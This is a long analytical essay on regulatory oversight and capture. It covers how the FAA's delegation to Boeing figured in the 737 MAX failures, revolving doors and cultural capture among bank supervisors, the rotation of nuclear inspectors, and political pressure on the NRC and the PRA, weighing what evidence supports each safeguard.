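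Engineers rate a possible failure by its worst likely effect, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. The rating for MCAS depended on how quickly pilots would react. In its guidance, the FAA assumed that they would respond to such a fault within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to deal with an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic".

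One pilot's result in one simulator session does not establish how airline crews would behave, but it was a good reason to run more tests or design the system so that a slow reaction would not matter. Boeing did neither and continued to assume that pilots would respond quickly. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. The ten-second result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that the FAA received it, though the rules did not require Boeing to send it.

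In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to present MCAS to regulators. The minutes recorded a concern that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it as an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s already had, and a unit member agreed. This made MCAS look like something the FAA already understood and could safely delegate, though the description was not plainly false, because the two systems moved the same surface.

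In December 2015 a unit member asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one angle-of-attack sensor. It was, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design. Software that compared the plane's two sensors could have switched MCAS off whenever they disagreed, even without identifying which one was wrong.

Test flights showed that the MAX did not meet the FAA's requirements for handling near a stall, when the wings begin to lose lift, so Boeing decided to let MCAS operate at lower speeds and move the stabilizer much further. The general manager of the MAX programme and its chief project engineer approved the change on 30 March 2016. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA within hours to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual that tells crews how the aircraft works, and the FAA agreed.

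The officials who accepted that request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the redesign. The FAA had agreed to leave a weaker version of the system out of the manual, and pilots then flew with a stronger version they had never heard of. Prosecutors later charged the technical pilot with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

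Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a sensor failed, even though MCAS could now push the nose down much harder. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), a trade press article on the inspector general's timeline, adds that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the modifications. According to Courthouse News, FAA staff involved in the flight tests knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. At Davis-Besse, too, different parts of the regulator each had some of the facts, and nobody brought them together.

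Information also failed to reach the top of Boeing's own project. The chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on advice from engineers, none of whom formally worked for him.

During a test flight in June 2016, MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the aircraft's trim. A unit member raised concerns about this and about the effect of faulty sensor readings, but Boeing's test pilots and other colleagues discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague replied that he did not think so, although the pilot could end up fighting MCAS and get the aircraft badly out of trim, which is what later happened in both crashes. The unit member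 did not take the concerns to the FAA.

In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted Level B training, which it estimated would take about two hours. Boeing had planned for up to 16 hours of computer training. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

### A warning light that did not work

The House committee describes another case, which is easier to judge than MCAS because Boeing knew it was breaking a clear requirement. Every MAX was supposed to warn its pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. A software error linked the warning to an optional display that most airlines had not bought, so more than 80% of the aircraft had no working warning.

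Boeing complained to its software supplier about the error in August 2017, though it had tested and approved the same software two years earlier. It then decided to delay the correction until 2020, when it planned to introduce a larger version of the MAX. A unit member consented to the delay. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and it gave Lion Air a manual that described the warning as if it worked. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

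The FAA did not consider the warning necessary for safe flight. But the warning was part of the approved design, so it had to work on every MAX that Boeing built, as the acting head of the FAA later confirmed. A basic job of unit members is to ensure that each aircraft matches its approved design, yet one of them helped Boeing postpone fixing the warning for three years without telling the FAA.

### The FAA's decision between the crashes

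On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings during a flight to Jakarta, and MCAS began to push the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, which saved the aircraft. The captain reported several warnings afterwards but did not mention cutting the power. The next day the aircraft was flown by another crew, who did not know to do this. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

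Within days, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with a nose-down movement caused by a faulty sensor. Neither mentioned MCAS, though the FAA had included the name in a draft and then deleted it. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines on 10 November, after the airlines had asked about it.

In December FAA staff estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX fleet would have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. That month Boeing told the FAA that it had not reassessed possible failures after the 2016 redesign. It also said it had not studied the loss of one sensor followed by false readings from the other, because it considered that combination extremely improbable. FAA officials did not treat any of this as a breach of the rules. They let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on new software, and said they lacked the data to justify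 grounding it.

A lifetime total can make a short delay seem safe. If the fleet flew for 30 years and the crashes were spread evenly, the estimate would imply one every two years, so a five-month wait would carry roughly a one-in-five chance of another crash. The chance would have been lower in 2018 because the fleet was still small, but that small fleet had already had a crash after only 17 months of service. One accident is weak statistical evidence, but it should have made officials wonder whether their estimate was too low. Even if the estimate was right, few passengers would have accepted the risk had they known about it.

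The estimate also seems not to have reached everyone who needed it. A year later the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety told congressional staff that he was not familiar with its details. He also could not recall any conversation with Boeing about the MAX between the two crashes, although emails show that in January 2019 he arranged to speak to a Boeing executive about Lion Air.

That month Boeing still maintained that it had been right to leave MCAS out of the training manual, and it recommended Level A training for the revised system. On 1 March the FAA replied that Level A might not be enough. Nine days later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had failed and MCAS had activated four times. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March.

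Government officials, not unit members, decided to keep the MAX flying, using a government estimate of the danger. That decision may have been the most harmful mistake in the case, and ending delegation would not have prevented it.

### Pressure on unit members

By 2015, before it certified the MAX, the FAA was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing, over matters such as badly shaped fasteners and tools left inside aircraft. The investigations also found that employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had represented Boeing instead. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 barred the two most senior people in the ODA from advocating for the company.

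Boeing paid $12 million under the settlement and risked another $24 million if it failed to improve. The full $36 million was less than a fifth of the minimum Boeing stood to lose on the Southwest contract if the FAA required simulator training. A penalty of that size could do little to offset the commercial reasons for hiding MCAS.

In November 2016, at the height of work on the MAX, Boeing surveyed its unit members. More than 520 people took part, and 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. About 31% had felt it more than once, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules, and confusion between their duties to the FAA and their work as Boeing's technical experts. Congress learned of the survey from a whistleblower.

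The survey measured perceptions, and people may have meant different things by "undue pressure", since a deadline that one engineer resents may seem normal to another. The survey also doesn't show that anybody approved an unsafe part. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out to Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report pressure. But that makes the 29% more troubling, because it means many people knew the procedure and were afraid to use it. The survey was also Boeing's own, and the company had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

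The House committee found four instances on the MAX in which unit members failed to represent the FAA's interests, though it acknowledged that some of these broke no rule. Several unit members had noticed the right problems and raised them with colleagues, but the warnings stayed inside Boeing. An engineer whose colleagues have dismissed a concern needs some confidence to take it to a regulator, especially when those colleagues influence the engineer's pay and promotion.

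The FAA had evidence of the problem by then. According to the inspector general's timeline, quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*, concerns about undue pressure on ODA staff at several Boeing sites led the FAA to take formal compliance action in November 2018, too late to affect the MAX's certification. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of pressure on or interference with unit members. The FAA also collected some of the penalties it had deferred under the 2015 settlement.

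### How much of the blame belongs to delegation

Defenders of delegation can point out that American aviation became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on company engineers. The inspector general criticized how the FAA handled the MAX but called the agency's historical safety record excellent. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary supported keeping the system. The FAA responded with a plan for improvements in May 2020, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The House committee examined only Boeing's ODA, so its findings do not show that other manufacturers' units have the same problems.

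The safety record is good evidence that delegation can work, but weaker evidence for the version Boeing used, because much of the record comes from the period when the FAA chose company engineers itself and dealt with them directly. Better engines, pilot training and air traffic control also made flying safer, so the accident rate alone can't show how much delegation helped or hurt.

Another defence is that everyone followed the rules. The two senior Republicans responsible for aviation in the House said in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* that the certification process "was followed" and that decisions rested on assumptions that now needed re-examination. The inspector general also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. The House committee's Democrats argued that if an aircraft model could comply with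 the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules needed repair.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. The rules did not require Boeing to hand over the ten-second test result, and they allowed officials to accept a late change without gathering complete information about it. But somebody at the FAA could have asked how MCAS would behave if its sensor failed, and officials with discretion are supposed to ask such questions even when no rule requires it.

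The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reached a similar conclusion in October 2019. It found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The FAA could have safely delegated the routine checks on MCAS if it had first understood the system well enough to tell which checks were routine.

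In February 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* reached much the same view. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Its guidance did not deal well with adding new technology to old aircraft, and engineers in its Boeing office struggled to do certification work while also overseeing the ODA. The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its staff were independent enough.

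Replacing unit members with government engineers would have solved only part of the problem, because officials with direct authority can also misunderstand a system or give way to a company. FAA employees accepted the exception for the alerting system, agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual and kept the MAX in service after the first crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that FAA reviewers had missed a flaw in Boeing's assessment of battery fires on an earlier aircraft, the 787. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists on the 787's protection against lightning.

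Delegation does make such mistakes harder to discover, though. If a government engineer misjudges a report, a colleague may later read it and disagree. When a unit member approves a report inside Boeing, the FAA may never look at it, and the engineers who doubt it are Boeing employees. Some of the most important facts about the MAX never reached the FAA, whereas the supervisors of the Co-operative Bank and Davis-Besse had the crucial facts and failed to use them.

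### What Congress and the FAA changed

Before the crashes, Congress had been trying to make certification quicker and simpler. In December 2020 it changed direction and passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions answer particular failures on the MAX:

- **Disclosure.** Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The House committee had argued for such a duty because Boeing had been free to keep the ten-second test result to itself.
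- **Delegation.** The FAA must review a critical new design feature, and the assumptions about how pilots will react to it, before it can delegate findings on that feature.
- **Unit members.** The FAA must approve people whom aircraft manufacturers select as unit members, and it provides advisers whom they can consult directly. This partly restores the personal link that the ODA had weakened.
- **Penalties.** The FAA can impose larger fines on manufacturers that put undue pressure on unit members.

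The MAX returned to service after a 20-month grounding. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, and the FAA now required simulator training. In a report based partly on whistleblowers' accounts, the Senate Commerce Committee alleged that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests the FAA ran before the MAX's return, which measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If that is right, Boeing interfered with the evidence on pilot reaction times, the same assumption that had failed in both crashes.

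The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA accepted them all. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) drew attention to one of the largest remaining tasks, directing the FAA's oversight of ODAs towards the greatest risks. Two recommendations were still open in June 2026, more than five years after the FAA accepted them, and both concern FAA decisions that mattered on the MAX. One is to update the changed product rule so that it deals better with new technology and exceptions. The other is to improve records and procedures in the group that evaluates training and crew operations.

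The 2020 Act also required an expert panel to examine safety culture at manufacturers with ODAs. In its February 2024 report on Boeing, the panel found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit members, which reduced the opportunities for interference, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

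### The door plug

The FAA oversees production separately from design, because a factory can build a certified design incorrectly. Every new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, warned the head of the programme that exhausted employees were bypassing established procedures to keep up with the schedule. He recommended stopping the production line, but Boeing kept it running and continued to increase output.

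The House committee found no evidence that these production problems contributed to the MAX crashes, but they were still a serious warning. Pierson wrote to the FAA three times after the second crash. By his account, the agency took five months to arrange an interview with him, and did so only after members of Congress publicly pressed it. By March 2020 the FAA had also interviewed more than a dozen employees at the factory. Pierson thought the officials who interviewed him were good, but he called the FAA's response "dangerously slow".

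On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Everyone survived. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the plug to allow repairs to nearby rivets, and that nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the plug's removal, so nothing prompted an inspector to check it afterwards.

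The accident had nothing to do with MCAS or the approval of the design. The FAA had been issuing the airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft itself since 2019, so a unit member wrongly signing the final certificate was not the cause either. By the time the FAA inspects an aircraft for that certificate, cabin panels cover the door plug, and an official walking through would be unlikely to notice missing bolts. To catch the mistake, someone had to watch the repair or check how the factory recorded such work. The NTSB criticised the FAA's oversight of production as well as Boeing's training and supervision of its workers.

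The FAA limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month and sent more inspectors to the factories of Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that made the aircraft's body. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told the Senate in June 2024 that the agency's earlier approach had been "too hands-off" and had focused too much on paperwork and not enough on inspection. The change made the FAA's approach more like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of resident inspectors, though FAA inspectors watch an assembly line rather than an operating plant.

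### The return of authority to Boeing

The FAA kept Boeing's ODA in place but took back particular powers, including the right to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed the ODA for three years, and in late September it began to return some of that authority, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates for the two models in alternate weeks. In October it also let Boeing increase MAX production.

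The FAA shared the work so that its inspectors could spend more time watching production. The door plug case supports this argument, because a government signature on the finished aircraft did not make up for a missing production record. But the benefit depends on the FAA using the time that way, and on unit members being willing to refuse a certificate when an aircraft is due for delivery. A Senate Commerce Committee report based on whistleblowers' accounts had described schedule pressure on production staff in both the 787 and MAX programmes.

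Alternating weeks also lets the FAA compare its own inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's unit members. If its inspectors regularly find more faults on similar aircraft, the FAA will have evidence that the unit members are missing faults or letting them through, and it can take the authority back without waiting for an accident. The FAA had no such comparison when it delegated work on MCAS.

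## How supervisors lose independence from firms and from governments

Boeing paid and managed the unit members who judged its work, which helps explain why some of them felt pressure. Bank supervisors and resident inspectors work for the government, but they can lose their independence too. They may hope for a job at the firm, or come to see its risks the way its staff do. They may also answer to politicians who want the industry to grow faster. A safeguard against one of these problems often does nothing about the others. For example, banning examiners from taking a bank's money does not stop them from trusting the bank too much.

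### The prospect of a job at the bank

In the simplest account of capture, an examiner goes easy on a bank and the bank later rewards the examiner with a well-paid job. Liberty Street Economics (2015), the New York Fed's research blog, calls this the "quid pro quo" view. The exchange doesn't require an agreement, because an examiner who knows that banks recruit from the agency may avoid getting a reputation for being difficult.

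If most examiners behaved like this, banks would hire the lenient ones, and fewer examiners would leave for banks when their agency was being strict. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested that prediction. They collected about 35,000 career histories from a professional networking site, covering people who had worked for federal and state bank regulators over 25 years. They compared job moves with how often each regulator took severe enforcement action, such as ordering a bank to stop a practice, in a given state and year.

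They found that more people left regulation for the private sector when enforcement was intense, which is the opposite of what the quid pro quo view predicts. The number joining regulation rose by even more. The pattern held when they compared different states in the same year, so the national economy does not explain it. They suggest that examiners learn complicated rules on the job and then sell that knowledge to banks that have to comply. If so, the hope of a bank job might tempt regulators to make rules too complex, rather than to supervise too softly.

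This is good evidence that leniency is not the usual way into a bank job, but it cannot rule out individual deals. If enforcement in one state doubled and banks there hired 20 examiners to help them comply, one of the 20 could have earned the job by dropping a finding, and total hiring would still have risen. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve to some extent" for this kind of reason. They also cite a 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, which found that commissioners who later joined the industry had voted more in its favour during their final year. A commissioner's vote matters more to a company than one examiner's draft, which several colleagues will review, so the danger may be greatest among senior officials.

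GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a review of capture risk at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), looked at how OCC employees found jobs at banks. From 2015 to 2017, 86 employees told the OCC that they were leaving for a bank or its parent company. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or from bank officials who approached them, including chief executives. Examiners were therefore often getting job offers through personal contacts with the industry they supervised. People in many professions find work this way, and it does not prove that anybody did a favour.

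The usual safeguard is a waiting period. An American examiner who led supervision of a large bank for at least two months of their final year may not accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving. The OCC's highest-paid staff may not lobby the agency on behalf of a new employer for a year, though they can start work at most banks immediately. The OCC also reviews the past work of examiners who accept a job at a bank they supervised, and it generally forbids staff to own bank shares.

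These rules remove the most direct rewards for leniency. But a bank can still hire its former examiner after a year, and a rival bank that values the examiner's lenient reputation can hire them immediately. GAO recommends such restrictions because they would plausibly help, but it hasn't measured whether they change how examiners behave. It also warns that too many restrictions would reduce the number of people willing to do the job.

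Bank regulators already struggle to keep such people. Of those who entered bank regulation in 1988, 88% stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who entered two decades later. The best educated tended to leave soonest. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' warning that limits on moves between regulators and banks could make recruitment even harder. A stricter ban on taking bank jobs would not have helped the Federal Reserve find the expertise that Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors lacked.

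### Coming to think like the bank

Examiners can adopt a bank's point of view even if they never go to work for one, which GAO calls cultural capture. They spend their days with the bank's staff, who usually know more about the business and supply most of the information. Over time, examiners come to value these relationships. Objecting then becomes personally harder, and they may start to wonder whether the bank's experts are right after all.

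In 2009 the New York Fed, the regional Federal Reserve Bank that supervises many of the largest American banks, asked the finance professor David Beim to review its failures before the financial crisis. His report described a culture too risk-averse to respond quickly to new problems. Some staff told him that supervisors deferred too much to banks and were therefore less aggressive in looking for problems and following up on them. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

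Beim's evidence is employees' opinions of their own organisation, so it cannot show how many more findings supervisors would have made without the deference. Still, people inside an agency can notice things that statistics don't show. Fourteen years later, the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank also blamed supervisors' reluctance to be hard on management.

After Beim's report, the New York Fed hired a group of expert examiners. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks follow the rules. The Fed placed her inside Goldman Sachs in November 2011. ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed* reports that it fired her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In one, officials discussed how to respond to an unusual Goldman deal that the senior Fed official at the bank called "legal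 but shady". This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra* broadcast a recording of a supervisor telling her how an examiner should talk and act to succeed at the Fed.

Segarra sued, claiming that the Fed had fired her for refusing to withdraw a negative finding about Goldman. A judge dismissed the case because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under, without deciding whether she was right. The Fed maintained that it had fired her for unrelated reasons, PBS News Hour reported.

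The recordings are rare direct evidence of how supervisors talk when no outsider is listening, but they come from one examiner at one bank, and journalists chose the extracts that the public heard. The "shady" remark is ambiguous. The official had noticed something wrong, which the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank failed to do with its bonds, and officials can reasonably disagree about how hard to press a bank over a lawful transaction. The career advice is more troubling because it suggests that Segarra's own colleagues, as well as the bank, pressed her to be agreeable.

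### What examiners' files left out

GAO examined whether anyone could detect a captured decision at the OCC. At the time, the OCC had about 720 examiners for the 20 largest national banking groups, and some teams worked in the banks' offices. GAO interviewed 69 staff members and read the papers from three examinations.

In two of the three cases, examiners had proposed a formal finding that did not appear in the final letter to the bank, and the papers did not explain how the team decided to drop it. In one case, the bank had started to fix the problem and another regulator planned to look into it, which may have justified the decision. But OCC policy required staff to delete earlier drafts. One letter on file was the ninth version, and the previous eight were gone. At one regional Federal Reserve Bank, by contrast, a note-taker had to record any disagreements when staff met to discuss their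 findings.

Bank officials also sometimes bypassed examiners and went to OCC executives. Six of the people GAO interviewed said some executives preferred to deal with the bank themselves and might not tell the examination team. Bonuses for avoiding formal findings gave some bankers a good reason to try this. The OCC replied that talking to banks is an essential part of supervision and that its staff could judge which conversations to record. That describes the job fairly, but if a conversation went unrecorded, no one could tell from the file whether an executive had corrected an examiner's mistake or done the bank a favour.

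The Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticized the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for having little means of finding a captured examiner. When the OCC assessed its own risk of capture, it considered only the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners moved between banks. GAO did not identify a captured examiner, and three examinations are too few to represent the whole agency.

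The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations, but GAO now lists seven of them as implemented. Examiners must record why a proposed finding did not reach the bank. GAO still wants the OCC to check for conflicts of interest when it assigns staff to a bank, and to track informal recommendations, which examiners may be tempted to use in place of a formal finding. Better records won't make examiners less sympathetic to a bank, but they let colleagues and auditors question the examiners' decisions.

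The OCC had also planned to move examiners out of the largest banks' offices. In late 2017 Joseph Otting, the agency's new head, cancelled the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

### Rotation and what it throws away

Most agencies try to prevent cultural capture by rotating staff. The OCC moves the examiner in charge of each large bank after five years. Its team leaders must change positions after ten years, but they can move to another OCC position at the same bank and stay for another ten.

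The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has debated rotation for longer than most supervisors, because its inspectors have to move house when they rotate. It first limited a resident inspector to three years at a plant, extended this to five in 1981, dropped the fixed limit in 1984, and restored the five-year limit in 1988. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) explains to the commissioners why the agency was about to try seven years, which is still the limit. One reason was that suspending the five-year rule for two years would save $1.75 million in relocation costs.

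Any limit on how long an inspector can stay at a plant discards knowledge. In GAO's 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, inspectors generally estimated that they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a plant. Some added that, after a couple of years, they began to see patterns in faults that had once looked isolated, which led them to deeper problems. If learning a plant takes 18 months, an inspector spends half of a three-year posting learning it, 30% of a five-year posting and about 21% of a seven-year one. A longer posting gives the NRC more useful work for each move, but it also gives the inspector more time to grow comfortable with the company.

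Davis-Besse illustrates the dangers of both rotating inspectors and leaving them in place. An inspector who arrived in 1999 could have taken the constant cleaning of the air coolers as normal, while one who had been there since 1995 would have remembered that they had seldom needed it. But the longer-serving inspector would also have heard FirstEnergy blame leaking flanges many times and might have stopped questioning it, whereas a newcomer might have asked to see the reactor head.

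The evidence that rotation protects objectivity is thin. Callan writes that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to it, but offers no measurement. GAO noted in 1983 that the NRC had not found lost objectivity to be a significant problem. Canada had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and had identified no cases of lost objectivity. Both countries' regulators may have been bad at noticing the problem, and GAO described the NRC's tests of objectivity as limited, so these findings do not prove that rotation is unnecessary.

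The drawbacks of relocating inspectors are better documented. When the NRC began sending its regional inspectors to live near plants, 17% of its reactor operations inspectors left in one year, up from 3.5% the year before. Most of those who left had received notice of a move or expected one. In the early 1980s the NRC estimated that an inspector lost about $7,700 on each relocation.

By 1997, ordinary turnover was removing more plant knowledge than the limit on inspectors' time at a plant. That year 39 inspectors, about 22% of the total, left the resident programme, and junior residents had been at their plants for less than 17 months on average. If everyone had stayed for the full five years, the average would have been about two and a half years. Letting inspectors stay for seven years has little effect if most of them leave after three.

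In 1983 GAO suggested ways for the NRC to get a fresh view of a plant without losing its resident inspector. The NRC could change each resident's supervisor every three years, have supervisors visit the plant every month, and send residents to another plant for two weeks at a time. One inspector pointed out that he had to judge whether a plant was clean, and that seeing other plants would help him decide what standard to apply. Bank supervisors use horizontal reviews for much the same purpose.

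In guidance from the same decade, the NRC also told managers to watch for warning signs, such as an inspector relying on a company's information without checking it. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse did this when they accepted that FirstEnergy would deal with the acid on the reactor head, and their managers did not notice. Rotation can replace an inspector who has become too trusting, but the agency still needs managers who check what the next one reports.

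### Political control of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Elected governments have good reasons to influence regulators. They appoint the people in charge, approve budgets and decide how much risk the public should accept in return for cheaper power or credit. The danger is that supervisors may come to expect punishment for reaching an unwelcome conclusion about a particular firm.

The law gives the NRC some protection. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president may remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Only the commissioners can issue a reactor licence.

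In 2025 President Trump tested these arrangements. Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* describes a February executive order that required independent agencies, including the NRC, to send their regulatory decisions to the White House before making them final. On 23 May another order required reform of the NRC itself. Christopher Hanson, one of the Democratic appointees on the Commission, was due to serve until 2029, but the White House suddenly removed him in June. Reports then emerged that an official from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, expected the NRC to "rubberstamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already approved. Members of Congress, former commissioners and former staff warned that this could politicise safety decisions.

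Much of the case for seeing this as a democratic correction comes from Stein, who works for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power. The NRC has a legal duty to enable nuclear power as well as to protect the public. Its internal standard gives commissioners 18 to 60 days to vote on staff proposals, but since 2019 they have taken 270 days on average and met the standard only 20% of the time. Individual commissioners have also blocked decisions by withholding their votes. Presidents have always used appointments to make the agency stricter or more lenient, and Congress has forced it to revoke a policy. In Stein's view, the NRC was never wholly independent of politics, and Congress did not intend it to be.

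In a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf object that the May order reduces the NRC's independence and puts pressure on it to reconsider two foundations of radiation safety without a tested replacement. The two foundations are the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk, and the principle that companies should keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Guerra and Khlaaf expect politics to distort the weighing of costs and benefits, exposing the public to more risk. They trace part of the pressure to AI companies, which want large amounts of nuclear electricity quickly.

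Each side is partly right, because the government did several different things. A published order to work faster or review a standard can be challenged, and some pressure is justified when an agency misses its own deadlines four times out of five. A comment that the NRC should rubberstamp another department's approvals is harder to defend. Stein himself considers it critical that nobody can push the agency to approve a reactor before it finishes the safety evaluation.

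Dismissing Hanson was also a poor way to speed up the Commission. It needs three votes to act, and according to Stein its decisions took longer between 2016 and 2018, when it had only three members. The remaining commissioners now have reason to wonder whether their terms protect them from dismissal, and that could affect how they vote even if nobody mentions a particular reactor to them.

Several internal checks survived these events. NRC staff carry out safety evaluations largely on their own, and can force a review by filing a formal disagreement. A committee of outside experts examines reactor applications at public meetings and publishes its advice. Commissioners can overrule both the staff and the committee, but they would have to do so with the opposing advice on the public record. The dispute has centred on licences for new reactors, so it provides little evidence about whether resident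 inspectors at existing plants feel more or less free to report what they see.

### The Prudential Regulation Authority's growth objective

British ministers have influenced the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) through legislation rather than dismissals. In 2023 Parliament gave the PRA a secondary objective of helping the economy to grow and British finance to compete internationally. The PRA pursues this objective while promoting the safety and soundness of firms, which still comes first.

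Every year the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) publishes measures of its progress, some of which it has agreed with the Treasury. In the year to February 2026, it closed every application from firms and senior managers within the legal deadline (PRA, 2026). It closed 1,250 senior manager cases and refused none, although applicants withdrew 31. It estimates that its 2025 changes cut firms' administrative costs by £65.9 million. In a survey that 438 firms answered, 95% agreed that they had an effective relationship with the PRA, and 56% agreed that its approach made Britain a more attractive place to do business.

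Supporters of the objective can argue that Parliament is entitled to correct a regulator that is too cautious. Officials get the blame when a bank fails but not when a bank never makes a useful loan, so they may need a push to be less cautious. Parliament set the objective openly and ranked it below safety, and the published figures let outsiders see what the PRA is doing to meet it.

The risk is that officials will pay most attention to what the Treasury can count. The PRA can measure the paperwork it has abolished, but it would struggle to measure the failures its supervisors have prevented. The results are also ambiguous. Banks may report a good relationship with supervisors who are clear and competent, or with supervisors who ask few awkward questions. A refusal rate of zero could mean that the PRA approves everybody, or that weak candidates withdraw when they expect to be refused. The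 figures include banks' capital ratios, which remain healthy, but the American savings and loan case showed that healthy ratios can prove very little.

The Treasury now intends to shorten the deadline for approving senior managers from three months to two, which the PRA already meets in most cases. The change will benefit good candidates, but it will give officials a month less to investigate candidates they have doubts about. Nobody has yet measured whether the growth objective changes what supervisors ask or require, and doing so will be difficult because their letters to banks are confidential.

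### Who pays the regulator

GAO lists industry fees among the possible threats to a regulator's independence. The PRA, the NRC and the OCC all charge the firms they oversee. The worry is reasonable, since most people don't like to offend whoever pays them, but the effect depends on what the firm can do with its money.

An American bank can exchange its national charter for a state one, which changes its main supervisor and the agency that collects its fees. A supervisor that might lose a large bank this way has a financial reason to be lenient. British banks and the owners of American nuclear plants cannot switch to a friendlier safety regulator. Plant owners also cannot withhold their fees from the NRC, and Congress decides how much the agency may spend.

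Public money does not guarantee independence. In 2009 the Federal Reserve was funded mainly by income from its own investments, yet Beim's interviewees described the New York Fed as deferential to banks. Taxes pay for most of the Federal Aviation Administration's work, and it still failed to question Boeing closely enough about the 737 MAX. Fees can also protect a regulator from politicians who would punish it by cutting its budget. GAO names fee funding as a risk but does not measure its effect.

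### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The safeguard with the best evidence is a second supervisor. Research on American banks that state and federal examiners take turns examining showed that an independent second opinion can change the result, though it did not test for capture.

There are plausible reasons for cooling-off periods, rotation, financial disclosure and fixed terms for commissioners. The drawbacks of these safeguards are easier to measure than the benefits, because an agency can count the inspectors who resign but not the favours that were prevented. A safeguard with small drawbacks may still be worth having. The case is weaker for compulsory relocation, which demonstrably drives experienced people away.

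Better records could help test some of these safeguards. OCC examiners now have to explain why a proposed finding did not reach the bank, so the agency could compare the findings dropped by examiners who later joined a bank with those dropped by colleagues who stayed. If those who left had dropped many more findings against their future employers, the agency would have the evidence of individual favours that Lucca and his colleagues could not get from career histories.

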